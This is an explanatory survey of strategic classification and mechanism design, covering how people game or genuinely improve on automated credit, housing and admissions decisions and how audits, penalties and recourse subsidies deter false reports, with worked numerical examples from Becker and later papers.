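# Audits and penalties against manipulation of automated decisions, their verification costs and their harm to truthful people

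## How people fake or improve, and how a decision maker checks

Banks, benefit agencies and universities use automated systems to decide whom to accept, and those systems often rely on facts that applicants report about themselves or can alter. To get a favourable decision, some applicants change their circumstances until they qualify, and others make false reports. The organisation that runs the system can discourage false reports by checking them and punishing the people who make them. But checks cost money, and a mistaken check can lead the organisation to punish someone who told the truth.

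A person whose loan application a bank has rejected can earn a credential that the bank's scoring rule rewards, inflate her income on the next form, or misstate her assets. Earning the credential is *recourse*, a real change that leads to a better decision. The other two are *manipulation*, which changes the data the system receives but not the underlying facts. Both recourse and manipulation can act on the same feature, such as income. Estornell, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification*, contrast an applicant who takes a second job to meet a loan's income requirement with one who merely reports a higher income. The bank may approve both applicants, but only the first has become more likely to repay.

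The bank here is the *decision maker* and the applicant is the *agent*. An *audit* checks whether a reported fact is true, and the decision maker may audit everyone or only a sample. A *penalty* is whatever the agent loses, beyond the favourable decision itself, after an audit finds a false report. Both depend on *verification power*, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, which is greater when a check catches false claims more often and flags true ones less often.

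### The decision rule as the only defence

Strategic classification is the study of automated decisions about people who react to the decision rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a decision rule. Contestant reads it and alters his data if acceptance is worth more to him than the cost of the alteration. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original data. The paper's opening example is school admissions. The number of books in the parents' home predicts success at school, so a school might score applicants on it, and parents who learn of this can fill an attic with unread books.

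Jury can defend against manipulation by raising the bar. Suppose a school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and a place is worth as much to parents as 50 books cost. If the school publishes a bar of 100, families with 51 to 99 books will buy enough to reach it. If the bar is 150, families with 100 books or fewer would have to spend at least as much as the place is worth, so the school admits only the children it wanted. Hardt and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of cost functions, an algorithm can find such a shifted threshold with accuracy arbitrarily close to the best achievable. However, families with 101 books, who deserved a place from the start, must now buy 49 more.

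Later work uses a stricter threshold to encourage improvement. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) compares cheating on an exam with studying for it, assuming that cheating is easier and that studying tends to raise the score more. A firm that anticipates both responses sets a higher threshold than a naive firm would. Cheating then succeeds less often, and some unqualified people study instead. The threshold is still the firm's only tool.

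When a feature is very easy to fake, even shifting the bar may fail, and the decision maker has to give the feature little weight or drop it. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) proves an extreme case of this. Its agents can lie about self-reported features without effort, as when a household seeking homeless services answers questions about drug or alcohol use. Without audits, a fixed scoring rule gives everyone reason to be truthful only if it ignores the self-reported answers. This discards information that might have shown who most needs the housing, and audits offer a way to keep it.

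Audits don't catch people who make a reported fact true without improving what it is meant to measure. An inspector who counted the books in the attic would find every one of them. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a credit example in which an applicant opens dummy credit card accounts, which raise her score but do nothing for her ability to repay. The accounts exist, so a check finds nothing false. Audits and penalties work against false reports, so this kind of manipulation remains a problem for whoever designs the rule.

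### Penalties and audit regimes

The literature describes two designs for using checks, one of which penalizes detected faking. In *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013), a hospital wants to stop employees from snooping in patients' records. It can inspect only one of many record accesses, so it commits to a probability of inspecting each and to a punishment rate. An employee is punished only if the hospital inspects the access that broke the rules. If a regulator or a journalist exposes a breach later, it hurts the hospital, but the employee doesn't receive this punishment. Punishment also harms the hospital, since high fines create a fearful workplace.

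In the model of Estornell, Chen and colleagues, a bank turns down credit card applicants and offers them a plan, such as paying off debt or raising their income. Applicants could falsely claim to have followed the plan, so the bank announces beforehand how likely it is to audit each report, within a limited audit budget. Applicants then choose whether to carry out the plan or only claim they did. The audit checks whether the claimed change took place, and an applicant who fails it loses the card and pays a fixed fine.

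Audit and penalty designs overlap heavily. A penalty requires a check first, and an audit without a fine still punishes a lying agent, because she loses the approval she lied to get. A useful way to distinguish the designs is by what the decision maker adjusts, either how much an agent loses if caught, or whom to check and with what probability.

The form of the penalty also affects how much a check has to find out. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses the example of the US Supplemental Security Income programme, which pays monthly cash only to applicants who report less than $2,000 in countable assets. Suppose someone with $6,000 reports $1,500. If the fine grows with the hidden sum, the agency must discover the $6,000. If the penalty is the same however much she hid, the paper points out, the agency only has to establish that her report is false. Virginia's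 treatment of toll evaders is one of the paper's examples of a penalty of this kind: the driver owes the unpaid toll and an administrative fee of up to $100.

### When faking stops paying

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives a condition for how much checking it takes to make the loan applicant earn the credential. The condition needs only a few lines of algebra.

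Let approval be worth u₊ to the agent, rejection 0, and detection u₋, which is zero or negative. The *stakes* Δ are the difference u₊ − u₋, so they include both the lost approval and the penalty. Let p be the *detection probability*, the chance that the decision maker catches a manipulating agent. If faking costs f to carry out, its expected payoff is

(1 − p)u₊ + pu₋ − f = u₊ − f − pΔ.

Recourse at cost r brings u₊ − r for certain. The agent has no reason to fake when the second payoff is at least as large as the first, and u₊ cancels from the comparison. What remains is

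pΔ ≥ D, where D = r − f.

The *gain from faking*, D, is what the agent saves by manipulating instead of taking the best honest option, ignoring any risk of detection. An audit in effect reduces the net gain from every fake by pΔ.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti put numbers on the lender's case. Approval is worth 1 and detection −1, so Δ = 2. Earning the credential costs 0.6, faking assets 0.2 and faking income 0.3. The applicant could also raise her income honestly, at 0.8, but the credential is cheaper. The full price of each route, with the risk of detection included, depends on p:

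| Route to approval | Price at p = 0.05 | Price at p = 0.20 | Price at p = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake assets | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Fake income | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With a 5% chance of detection, she misstates her assets. At 40% she earns the credential instead, although her costs and character are the same. She would switch well before 40%. A detection probability of p = 0.2 is enough for assets, where D is 0.4, and p = 0.15 is enough for income, where D is 0.3. Observers who saw only how customers behaved at a bank with 5% detection and a bank with 40% might conclude that the second had honest customers and the first did not.

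The bank has to guard against both fakes. If it checks assets at 40% and income at only 5%, faking income becomes the cheapest option, at 0.4, and the applicant will lie about income instead. A weaker penalty requires more frequent checks. If a caught applicant lost only the loan, Δ would fall to 1 and the required rates would double, to 40% for assets and 30% for income. Only the product pΔ enters her decision, so frequent checks with a mild penalty can deter her as much as rare checks with a harsh one. But the two mixes do different harm to people whom a check wrongly accuses, so the bank may still have reason to prefer one.

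Deterring lies does not always lead applicants to improve. If every honest route costs more than approval is worth, the applicant's best honest option is to give up, with a payoff of 0, and D becomes u₊ − f, which is 0.8 for the asset fake. Detection at 40% still stops her from lying, but she leaves without a loan or a credential. A lender that counted only the fall in false reports could not tell this outcome from one in which she earned the credential.

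The same condition appears in the earlier audit models, where lying is free, so f is zero. With n applicants, B audits, a fine C and approval worth u, Estornell, Chen and colleagues show that an agent prefers recourse if it costs no more than B(C + u)/n, provided recourse is worth having at all. Here B/n corresponds to p, and C + u to Δ. With 1,000 applicants, 100 audits, approval worth 1 and a fine of 3, everyone whose recourse costs 0.4 or less will take it.

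This result depends on three assumptions. First, agents know the rate of checking. If the bank secretly checks 40% of asset claims but applicants believe it checks 5%, they will behave as they would at 5%. Second, detection depends on which facts an agent fakes, not on the size of the lie. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that when bigger lies are easier to catch, an agent may do better to spread small lies over several fields. Third, a check does not harm a truthful agent.

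### The two errors of a check

A check can fail by missing a manipulator or by raising a *false flag*, which is a finding that a truthful agent has manipulated. Suppose the bank checks a quarter of all applications, and its check detects 80% of false reports and wrongly flags 4% of true ones. A manipulator's chance of detection, p, is then 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and a truthful applicant's chance of a false flag is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. The *false-flag ratio* α is the chance of a false flag divided by the chance of detection, here 0.05. Doubling the number of checks doubles both chances and leaves α unchanged, so lowering α requires a check that better distinguishes false reports from true ones.

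An audit can fully deter lying even if it would miss most lies. At p = 0.2 and Δ = 2, the applicant earns the credential even though a lie would succeed four times in five. False flags do a different kind of harm, because a truthful person loses a loan they earned and also receives a penalty meant for liars. In the lender's example, that person's payoff falls from 1 to −1.

False flags also weaken the incentive to be honest. If people who took recourse can be falsely flagged, they too face an expected loss, αpΔ, and the comparison of payoffs becomes (1 − α)pΔ ≥ D. The detection probability needed to stop the asset fake rises from 20% to about 21% when α is 0.05, and to about 29% when α is 0.3. If α reaches 1, the check flags honest and dishonest people equally often, and no penalty gives anyone a reason to tell the truth.

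Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2025), in *To Give or Not to Give?*, object that penalties and audits presuppose the power to verify. Tax systems can cross-check reported income, but a decision maker without such records may have little of that power. They also object that verification produces false positives, so large fines will sometimes fall on innocent people. All four authors had also worked on the 2023 audit model, which made the assumption they challenge here, that audits are reliable. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti allow for false flags and still favour checking, at the lowest rate that deters. Chen and colleagues would prefer a third party, such as a government, to pay part of the cost of recourse, which requires no checks. For the loan applicant, the third party would have to pay more than two thirds of the credential's price to bring it below 0.2, her cost of an unchecked lie about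 assets.

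## The case for severe penalties and few checks

A loan applicant has no reason to fake when pΔ, the chance of detection times the stakes, is at least D, her gain from faking. A bank can deter her by raising either p or Δ. Raising p requires paying investigators and buying records, but raising Δ may only require writing a larger penalty into the loan agreement. On this view, the bank should threaten a severe penalty and check very few applications.

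### Becker's argument

The argument goes back to a 1968 article by the economist Gary Becker, who meant it to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery and murder. The article, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), assumes that a person breaks the law when he expects to gain more from it than from the best other use of his time and money. A higher probability of conviction, p, or a larger punishment, f, discourages him. If he is indifferent to risk, only the product pf matters to him, so a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine deters him as much as a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine.

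Society's loss from offences has three parts in this model. The first is the net harm from the offences. The second is the cost of catching and convicting people, which rises with p because it takes police, judges and juries. In 1965 the United States spent more than $3 billion on police and courts, and separate estimates for seven major felonies put the cost at about $500 per reported offence. The third is the cost of the punishments, bpfO, where O is the number of offences and b is what society loses for each dollar that a punishment costs the offender. For prison, b is greater than 1, because the offender loses earnings and freedom and taxpayers also pay for the guards and buildings. For a fine, b is about zero, because someone else receives what the offender pays.

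If the authorities halve p and double f, the product pf stays the same, so the same people offend and do the same harm. The cost of punishments also stays the same, because half as many people receive punishments twice as large. But the cost of catching and convicting offenders falls, so in the model the authorities always gain by repeating the step. Becker concluded that the loss is smallest when p is arbitrarily close to zero and f is high enough to keep pf at the desired level. The argument is stronger if offenders dislike risk, because a rare, large punishment then deters them more than a frequent, small one with the same average.

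The halving step works for prison terms as well as for fines, but each additional year in prison costs society something, which limits how much deterrence is worth having. Fines avoid that cost. If catching offenders also cost nothing, the authorities could set fines high enough to stop every offence whose harm exceeds the offender's gain.

When D is 0.4 and the penalty is 1, the bank needs a 20% chance of detection to stop the loan applicant from faking her assets. Raising the penalty to 9 increases Δ from 2 to 10 and lowers the required chance to 4%. If the bank receives 10,000 applications and each check detects a false report 80% of the time, it must check 2,500 applications under the milder penalty and 500 under the harsher one. In both cases the applicant earns the credential instead of faking her assets, so she pays no penalty.

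Severe penalties could also address the objection by Chen and colleagues that many decision makers have little power to verify claims. A bank that cannot raise the probability of detection above 1% could still deter this applicant if Δ were 40. Becker discusses Jeremy Bentham's rule that a less certain punishment should be more severe, and agrees with it when the authorities cannot change the probability.

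### Putting a price on harshness

In Becker's model, a punishment costs society something only when an offender receives it. In the audit game of Blocki and colleagues, a harsh threat harms the hospital even if no employee snoops, because it makes the workplace fearful. The hospital commits to a probability pᵢ of inspecting each record access i, and to a single punishment rate x between 0 and 1 for all accesses. The harm from the threat is ax, where a is a positive constant. The employee then chooses the most profitable violation.

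Let a breach of record i be worth hᵢ to the hospital if its own inspection finds it, and a lower amount, hᵢ′, if an outsider exposes it. The employee gets eᵢ from a breach that the hospital inspects, before any punishment, and a higher amount, eᵢ′, from one that it does not. The two expected payoffs are

hospital: pᵢhᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)hᵢ′ − ax

employee: pᵢ(eᵢ − x) + (1 − pᵢ)eᵢ′.

The employee's payoff equals eᵢ′ − pᵢ(eᵢ′ − eᵢ + x). The expression in brackets corresponds to Δ, and a harsher rate raises it. The hospital moves first, and the employee knows its plan. Blocki and colleagues point out that the hospital gets a better payoff this way than if both sides chose at once, and that a public plan doesn't depend on secrecy to work.

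Replacing checks with harsher penalties may not save the lender money if those penalties also drive away honest customers. Suppose each percentage point of detection costs the lender 0.1, and each unit of penalty costs it 1 in business lost from honest customers alarmed by the terms. A penalty of 1 with 20% detection costs 2 + 1 = 3, which is the least the lender can spend and still deter the applicant. A penalty of 9 with 4% detection costs 0.4 + 9 = 9.4. If a unit of penalty costs only 0.04, the penalty of 9 becomes the cheapest choice. The case for severity therefore holds only when the cost per unit of penalty is small compared with the cost of checking.

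The best plan is hard to find when there are many records. The hospital can suppose that the employee will breach record 1, work out the best plan for that case, repeat this for every other record, and keep the best result. In each case, the plan must leave the supposed target at least as attractive to the employee as any other record. These conditions contain the products pᵢx, because the expected punishment is the chance of inspection times the rate of punishment. As a result, a compromise between two acceptable plans may be unacceptable. For example, inspecting with probability 0.8 and punishing at a rate of 0.1 gives an expected punishment of 0.08, and so does swapping the two numbers. Halfway between these plans, both numbers are 0.45 and the expected punishment is about 0.20, so a limit of 0.1 would allow both plans but forbid the compromise. This makes the problem non-convex, so the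 standard efficient methods for convex problems do not apply.

If the hospital fixes x in advance, the products disappear and a computer can quickly solve what remains. But the hospital can't reliably find the best x by starting at one value and moving towards better results, because its best payoff may rise, fall and rise again as x grows. It could try a fine grid of values, but when a is large the grid may need an exponential number of points.

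Blocki and colleagues found that, apart from some simple special cases, the hospital's best plan is to inspect each record other than the target either never or just often enough to make it exactly as tempting as the target. Sorting the n records by how tempting they are then leaves at most n cases for each target, and each case requires finding the roots of polynomials in x. The algorithm gives the hospital a payoff within any chosen margin ε of the best possible one. For each target, its running time grows no faster than n⁵K + n⁴ log(1/ε), where K is the number of bits in each input, so an extra decimal place of accuracy adds little time.

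*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extends the game to several inspectors who can each check only some of the targets, as when managers review only their own staff. The approximation remains efficient if the targets fall into a few types or if the inspectors' areas overlap little. The paper also lets the punishment differ between targets, and its reformulation of the problem cuts the time for a simpler grid search over 200 targets and 100 inspectors from 234 minutes to 81. However, it acknowledges that nobody knows the game's inputs with certainty. This matters most for *a*, since a hospital that underestimates the harm of a fearful workplace will choose too harsh a punishment rate.

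### Severity when audits never err

The case for severe penalties is strongest when audits are always right. A truthful agent then passes every check, so the size of the penalty doesn't affect her. If the penalty is also large enough to deter everyone from lying, no one ever pays it.

In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) describe an extreme case of this idea, a home exam where students report their own scores, between 0 and 1. The teacher retests each student with a tiny probability ε and gives anyone who lied a grade of −2/ε. If ε is 1%, a proven liar gets −200. A student who falsely claims a perfect score can then expect 0.99 − 2 = −1.01, while an honest student gets at least 0. Everyone therefore tells the truth, and all the grades are correct even though the teacher retests only about one student in a hundred. Das, Yu and Zhang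 likewise found that higher penalties help when audits are accurate. If a retest can be wrong, though, an honest student who does badly on it may get the −200, and a much smaller penalty may be best.

Becker himself gave reasons to stop short of the most severe penalties. Juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very high, which makes each conviction more expensive. A bank's investigators might hesitate in the same way. In the lender's example, moving from Δ = 2 to Δ = 10 saves checks as long as investigators still confirm more than a fifth of the lies they would have confirmed before, so they would have to hesitate a great deal to cancel the saving. A still harsher penalty could make them hesitate that much.

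Another of his reasons is unequal treatment. With 4% detection, one liar in 25 would lose 10 and the other 24 would keep their loans, although all 25 did the same thing. If society counts such inequality as a loss, the savings on checks may not make up for it. The argument also changes for people who like taking risks, because frequent small punishments deter them more than rare large ones. Becker thought early estimates for US felonies suggested that offenders were people of this kind.

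### When an agent cannot lose enough

A bank may simply be unable to impose a penalty of 9. *Limited liability* is a cap on how much an agent can lose, and it limits Δ. Since deterrence requires p to be at least D/Δ, the bank must make up for a lower Δ with more detection. For the asset fake, where D is 0.4, the figures are:

| What the applicant loses if the bank catches her | Δ | Detection needed |
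|---|---|---|
| The loan and a penalty of 9 | 10 | 4% |
| The loan and a penalty of 1 | 2 | 20% |
| The loan only | 1 | 40% |
| Half the value of the loan | 0.5 | 80% |

If she would lose less than 0.4, even certain detection would not deter her.

Some agents have too little money to pay a severe penalty. If everything the bank could recover from the applicant is worth 1, a written penalty of 9 still leaves Δ at 2. At 4% detection she would expect to lose only 0.08 by faking and would gain 0.4, so she would lie. Becker cites a study in which about half of those convicted of misdemeanours could not pay their fines. He accepted that society cannot rely on fines alone when the harm exceeds the offender's resources. He suggested payment by instalments, and prison or other punishments for those who still could not pay in full. But prison uses up resources, so the severe penalty is no longer a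 mere transfer, and a private lender cannot send anyone to prison. The bank therefore has to check more often. If it checks everyone at the same rate, that rate has to be high enough to deter the applicants from whom it can recover least.

The law can impose a similar limit on people who could afford to pay more. New York's 1965 statute, which Becker discusses, capped fines at $1,000 for its more serious class of misdemeanour and $500 for the less serious class. Meir and colleagues calculate how much checking a cap requires. Let ξ be the furthest that a grade can fall below zero. If the teacher wants every grade to be exactly right, she must retest a student who claims a score of t with probability t/(t + ξ). This is the condition pΔ ≥ D for a student who deserves zero, since a successful lie raises her grade by t and detection lowers it from t to −ξ, a drop of t + ξ. For a claim of 1, the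 required probability is 4% when ξ is 24, 20% when ξ is 4, and 50% when ξ is 1. If ξ is 0, so that a liar loses only the grade, the teacher must retest every student who claims a score above zero.

The teacher can reduce the number of retests by giving everyone a grade of at least γ. A liar then has less to gain, and the required retest probability for a claim above γ falls to (t − γ)/(t + ξ). Using the distribution of scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test, Meir and colleagues found that 20% of students would need a retest if the teacher accepted an average grade inflation of less than 5%. This holds even when liars lose nothing but the grade. They also proved that, with exact retests, no scheme that keeps students truthful and never punishes honest ones can achieve the same inflation with fewer retests. A benefit agency could similarly pay everyone a basic amount without checks,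 though it would then pay some people more than they qualify for.

Sometimes the decision maker can take away only the benefit itself. A college that discovers a false scholarship application may be able to withdraw only the payments it hasn't yet made. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, study a decision maker who awards one prize, such as a scholarship, job or grant. Each applicant privately knows how valuable he would be to the decision maker. She learns the winner's true value after awarding the prize, and can then destroy a fraction c of what the prize is worth to him. This fraction is less than 1 because the winner may have already enjoyed part of the prize, a court may side with him, or monitoring may miss the lie. When verification is uncertain, c is the chance of verifying the winner's value times the share of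 the prize he can lose.

Suppose the college gives the scholarship to whoever claims the greatest ability. A weak applicant who tells the truth has almost no chance, but if she makes the highest possible claim and wins, she still keeps a fraction 1 − c of the scholarship. Weak applicants therefore exaggerate, and middling and strong applicants have to do the same. Everyone then makes the same claim, so the college in effect chooses at random. To keep applicants truthful, the college must give the weakest at least 1 − c times the best applicant's chance of winning, which is 25% of that chance when c = 0.75 and 70% when c = 0.3.

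With many applicants, the best rule is a lottery among a shortlist. The college shortlists everyone who claims to be above a threshold, plus a random share of the others. Suppose there are at least 25 applicants and their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A random choice gives the college a winner worth 0.5 on average. Under Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's formula, the best rule raises this to 0.67 when c is 0.75, and to 0.83 when c is 0.96. Beyond a certain number, more applicants do not improve the result.

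The college cannot use Becker's remedy because no applicant can lose more than the whole scholarship, so c cannot exceed the probability of verification. If the college can reclaim the full amount, it must verify at least 75% of winners to reach c = 0.75. If it can reclaim only half, c cannot exceed 0.5 even if it verifies every winner.

A decision maker who can pay for inspections still faces this problem when punishments are limited. In *Mechanism Design with Costly Verification and Limited Punishments*, Li (2017) finds that the best rule in this case has two thresholds. The decision maker treats everyone below the lower threshold alike and everyone above the upper one alike, so she gives up some of her ability to pick the best applicant. With few applicants, only the lower group remains.

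The decision maker can make a liar lose more by checking before she awards the prize, because a liar she catches then gets none of it. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk compare their results with a 2014 model of this kind by Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, in which the decision maker verifies the highest claim whenever any claim passes a threshold. A lender that checks before it pays out can likewise ensure that an applicant it catches loses the whole loan. But if the lender cannot add a penalty, Δ is 1 and it needs a 40% detection rate to stop the asset fake, ten times the rate that would be enough with a penalty of 9.

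## The case for announced audits that steer people to genuine improvement

A lender that can't set the penalty for lying and doesn't have the money to check everyone has to decide which reports to audit. Several models show how best to use a limited number of audits when applicants know the plan in advance. In the simplest cases, the best plan gives every report that could win approval the same chance of an audit. If that chance is high enough, applicants who are able to improve will do so instead of lying.

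### Audits that make the truth worthwhile

Estornell and colleagues start with agents who can lie or tell the truth but cannot improve. For example, a housing agency learns some facts about a household from government records, such as its welfare payments, but relies on the household to report others, such as drug use. The agency publishes its scoring rule and audit plan, the households send in their reports, and the agency audits up to B households. If an audit exposes a lie, the household gets no housing and pays a fine c. Housing is worth 1 to every household, and a household loses nothing by lying unless an audit exposes the lie.

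The agency looks for the plan that minimizes the incentive to lie, meaning the most any household could expect to gain by lying if all the others told the truth. Suppose first that the agency houses everyone who scores above a cut-off. A household below the cut-off that lies to get above it expects to gain 1 − (1 + c)q, where q is its chance of an audit. It has nothing to gain from lying once (1 + c)q reaches 1, which is the lender's condition pΔ ≥ D with Δ = 1 + c and D = 1.

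The agency does not need to audit a household whose records put it above the cut-off whatever the truth about its drug use, because that household had no reason to lie. If a report describes a combination of facts that never occurs, the agency knows it is false and always audits it. Every other report above the cut-off is suspicious, and under the best plan the agency audits all suspicious reports with equal probability. Any lie that puts a household above the cut-off gets it the same housing, so a liar will tell whichever one the agency checks least, just as the loan applicant would lie about income if the bank mostly checked assets.

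Suppose 1,000 households apply, each has a 60% chance of sending a suspicious report, and the agency can carry out 250 audits. It will audit about 42% of the suspicious reports, so a fine of 1.4 times the value of the housing removes the incentive to lie. Homeless households are unlikely to have that much money. If they cannot pay any fine, the agency has to audit all 600 or so suspicious reports.

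### A fixed number of places

The agency often has only k homes and gives them to the k highest scorers. The value of a lie then depends on who else applies. A mild exaggeration might win a home one month but not the next, and when an audit removes a liar from the list, the next household moves up. Since some lies are worth more than others, auditing all applicants at the same rate may not be the best plan, and finding the best plan is computationally hard in general.

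Estornell and colleagues therefore study a simple substitute, in which the agency audits each of the k winners with probability B/k. No household gains by lying if (1 + c)B/k is at least 1. With 100 homes and 25 audits, a fine of 3 is enough, whether 1,000 or 10,000 households apply. With a fine of 1, the incentive to lie could be greater than under the best plan by as much as half the value of a home. Auditing the winners equally is again the best plan under a stricter standard, where telling the truth must be each household's best choice whatever the others' circumstances.

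### When applicants can also improve

Audits that only make people truthful leave rejected applicants no better qualified. *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification* adds the option of recourse. In its setting, a bank evaluates credit card applicants with a publicly known scoring model. The bank cannot adjust the model, since regulators typically expect banks to apply a valid model consistently. The bank first announces an audit policy, which sets each report's chance of an audit once all the reports are in and may use at most B audits on average. The n applicants then choose whether to take recourse and what to report, knowing their own circumstances but not each other's. Finally, the bank carries out the audits, and anyone caught misreporting loses the card and pays a fine C.

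Let approval be worth u, let recourse cost r, and let q be the chance of an audit. A rejected applicant can expect

recourse: u − r

manipulation: u − q(u + C)

inaction: 0.

A person never combines recourse (genuine improvement) with a lie. If recourse has already qualified her, lying would only expose her to a fine, and if she is going to lie anyway, she can skip the effort of improving.

In the earlier example, there are 1,000 applicants and 100 audits, approval is worth 1 and the fine is 3. If every report passes, the expected loss from an audit is 0.4, so a lie is worth 0.6. A fine of 11 raises the expected loss to 1.2, so a lie is then worth −0.2.

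| Cost of recourse | Choice when the fine is 3 | Choice when the fine is 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Improve, for a payoff of 0.7 | Improve, for a payoff of 0.7 |
| 0.7 | Lie, for a payoff of 0.6 | Improve, for a payoff of 0.3 |
| 1.2 | Lie, for a payoff of 0.6 | Give up, for a payoff of 0 |

The higher fine leads the second applicant to improve and the third to give up. People give up only when lying no longer benefits them. Until then, even someone who cannot afford recourse does better by lying than by giving up.

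An applicant's chance of being audited also depends on how many others lie, because each additional liar adds a report for the bank to check. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applicants already qualify, and recourse costs the other 800 more than approval is worth. The fine is 3. If all 800 lie, the bank audits 10% of the reports and each liar expects a payoff of 0.6. If all 800 give up, the bank has only 200 passing reports and can audit half of them, so a lone liar would expect to lose about 1. In either case, none of the 800 would gain by changing their behaviour alone, so the same policy could lead to 800 lies or to none.

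The 2023 analysis evaluates each policy by its worst case, the stable outcome with the most manipulation. It also proves that a policy which is best for that outcome is best for any other stable outcome.

### Equal audits for all accepted reports

The bank's best policy in this model is to give every passing report the same chance of an audit and never to audit a failing one. A liar can submit any passing report, so she picks the one with the lowest chance of an audit. Only that lowest chance affects her decision, and the bank makes it as high as possible by spreading its audits evenly.

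This policy is easy to run because the bank only has to count the passing reports and divide its budget among them. It doesn't have to know what recourse costs applicants or guess which of them are likely to lie.

However, this result depends on lying costing the applicant nothing. In the lender's example, income costs more to fake than assets, so the bank needs to catch 20% of asset fakes but only 15% of income fakes. Auditing both at 20% would waste some income checks. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti therefore give each fakeable feature its own audit rate. Equal rates suit facts that an applicant can misstate by typing a different number into a form, but are less suited to forged documents.

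### The bank's interests and the applicants'

*Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification* compares two decision makers. One wants as many applicants as possible to prefer recourse to manipulation, and the other wants only profit. When the fine is fixed, auditing applicants equally is the best policy for both. This holds whatever recourse costs, however applicants' circumstances vary, and even if some applicants value approval more than others.

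If an applicant whom the scoring model rejected lies and gets approved, the bank expects to lose money. It earns zero if an audit catches her, and zero or more if she improves enough to pass. The bank is therefore never worse off when an applicant improves instead of lying, so a selfish bank will use its audits just as a public-spirited one would.

The calculation leaves fines out of the bank's profit. A bank that kept the fines might earn more from catching liars than from approving people who had improved, and could then prefer a policy that left some people lying. So the agreement is more plausible when the fines go to someone else.

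As the audit budget or the fine rises, the bank's expected profit rises or stays the same, but the average applicant's payoff falls or stays the same. Audits make lying less rewarding without making recourse easier, so people who switch to recourse would have preferred to lie at the old rate. In the table above, the second applicant's payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.3 when the larger fine leads her to improve.

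### Spending audit money on subsidies

The bank can also encourage improvement by making it cheaper, for example by using part of its audit budget to pay for courses in managing money. If the bank spends b of its budget B on such a *recourse subsidy*, everyone's cost of recourse falls from r to s(b)r, where s(0) = 1 and s falls as b rises. The bank then has B − b left for audits.

If approval is worth the same to everyone, an applicant prefers recourse to lying when s(b)r is no more than the expected loss from an audit, which is proportional to B − b. Dividing by s(b) shows that the most expensive recourse the bank can bring about is proportional to

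(B − b) / s(b).

Both the profit-seeking bank and the one that wants more recourse should choose b to make this ratio as large as possible.

The 2023 paper works through the case s(b) = 1/(b + 1), in which each further unit of subsidy does less than the one before. The ratio becomes (B − b)(b + 1). Its slope is B − 1 − 2b, which is zero at

b = (B − 1)/2.

The bank thus spends nearly half of its budget on subsidies. With a budget of 9, it spends 4 on subsidies and 5 on audits, which cuts recourse costs to a fifth of what they were and raises the ratio from 9 to 25. If there are 1,000 applicants, approval is worth 1 and the fine is 3, the bank could persuade people to choose recourse if it originally cost them up to 0.1, compared with 0.036 with audits alone.

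That choice of s(b) strongly favors subsidies, because spending the price of a single audit on them halves the cost of recourse for every applicant, however many there are. Educational material that the bank writes once and gives to everyone might come close to this, but help with individual debts would not. The near-even split is therefore best read as an illustration.

More generally, the bank should subsidise recourse if some amount b brings s(b) down to 1 − b/B or lower, which means that the subsidy must cut recourse costs by at least as large a percentage as it takes from the budget. If a course uses 20% of the budget and lowers costs by 30%, the ratio rises by about 14%. If it lowers costs by only 10%, the ratio falls by about 11% and the bank should keep the money for audits. The third-party subsidy that Chen and colleagues prefer would not draw on the audit budget.

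The two decision makers may disagree about the split if approval is worth more to some applicants than to others. For example, credit may be less valuable to an applicant once she has raised her income. A subsidy lowers the cost of raising her income but doesn't make credit more valuable to her afterwards, whereas more audits make lying less attractive in either case. Suppose 300 applicants hesitate to raise their incomes mainly because credit would then be worth less to them, and 500 mainly because of the cost. Extra audits might persuade the 300, and a subsidy might persuade the 500. A decision maker who wanted the most recourse would then pay for the subsidy, but a bank that expected much larger profits from the 300 would pay for audits.

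### The best fine, and who pays it

So far the fine has been fixed. If the bank can choose it, the 2023 model borrows an idea from the audit game of Blocki and colleagues and charges the bank for harshness. Each unit of fine costs it γ, which stands for public anger at unfair penalties or pressure from regulators. Let F(k) be the share of applicants whose recourse costs k or less. When approval is worth u to everyone, the best policy is still to audit equally, and the best fine is the value of C that maximises

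nF(B(C + u)/n) − γC.

The first term is the number of applicants who prefer recourse to lying. Suppose their costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 1,000 applicants, 100 audits and u = 1. Each extra unit of fine then leads another 100 people to choose recourse, and at a fine of 9 everyone does. The bank should set the fine at 9 if it values 100 improvements more than avoiding a unit of harshness, and at zero if it values them less. If costs are bunched together instead, the best fine may lie between 0 and 9, at the point where raising it further would lead too few people to choose recourse to justify the added harshness.

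The total that applicants pay in fines first rises and then falls as enforcement grows. With the same 1,000 applicants, none of whom qualifies at first, and a fine of 3, the averages are:

| Audits | Applicants who lie | Liars caught | Total fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 800 | 40 | 120 |
| 125 | 500 | 62.5 | 187.5 |
| 200 | 200 | 40 | 120 |
| 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bank collects the most in fines when audits are common enough to catch many people but too rare to stop them from lying. With few audits, most people lie but the bank catches few of them, and with many, it could catch most liars but hardly anyone lies. Total fines also peak when each fine is moderate. If the bank makes 100 audits, total fines are 80 when each fine is 1, 200 when it is 4, and 80 again when it is 8.

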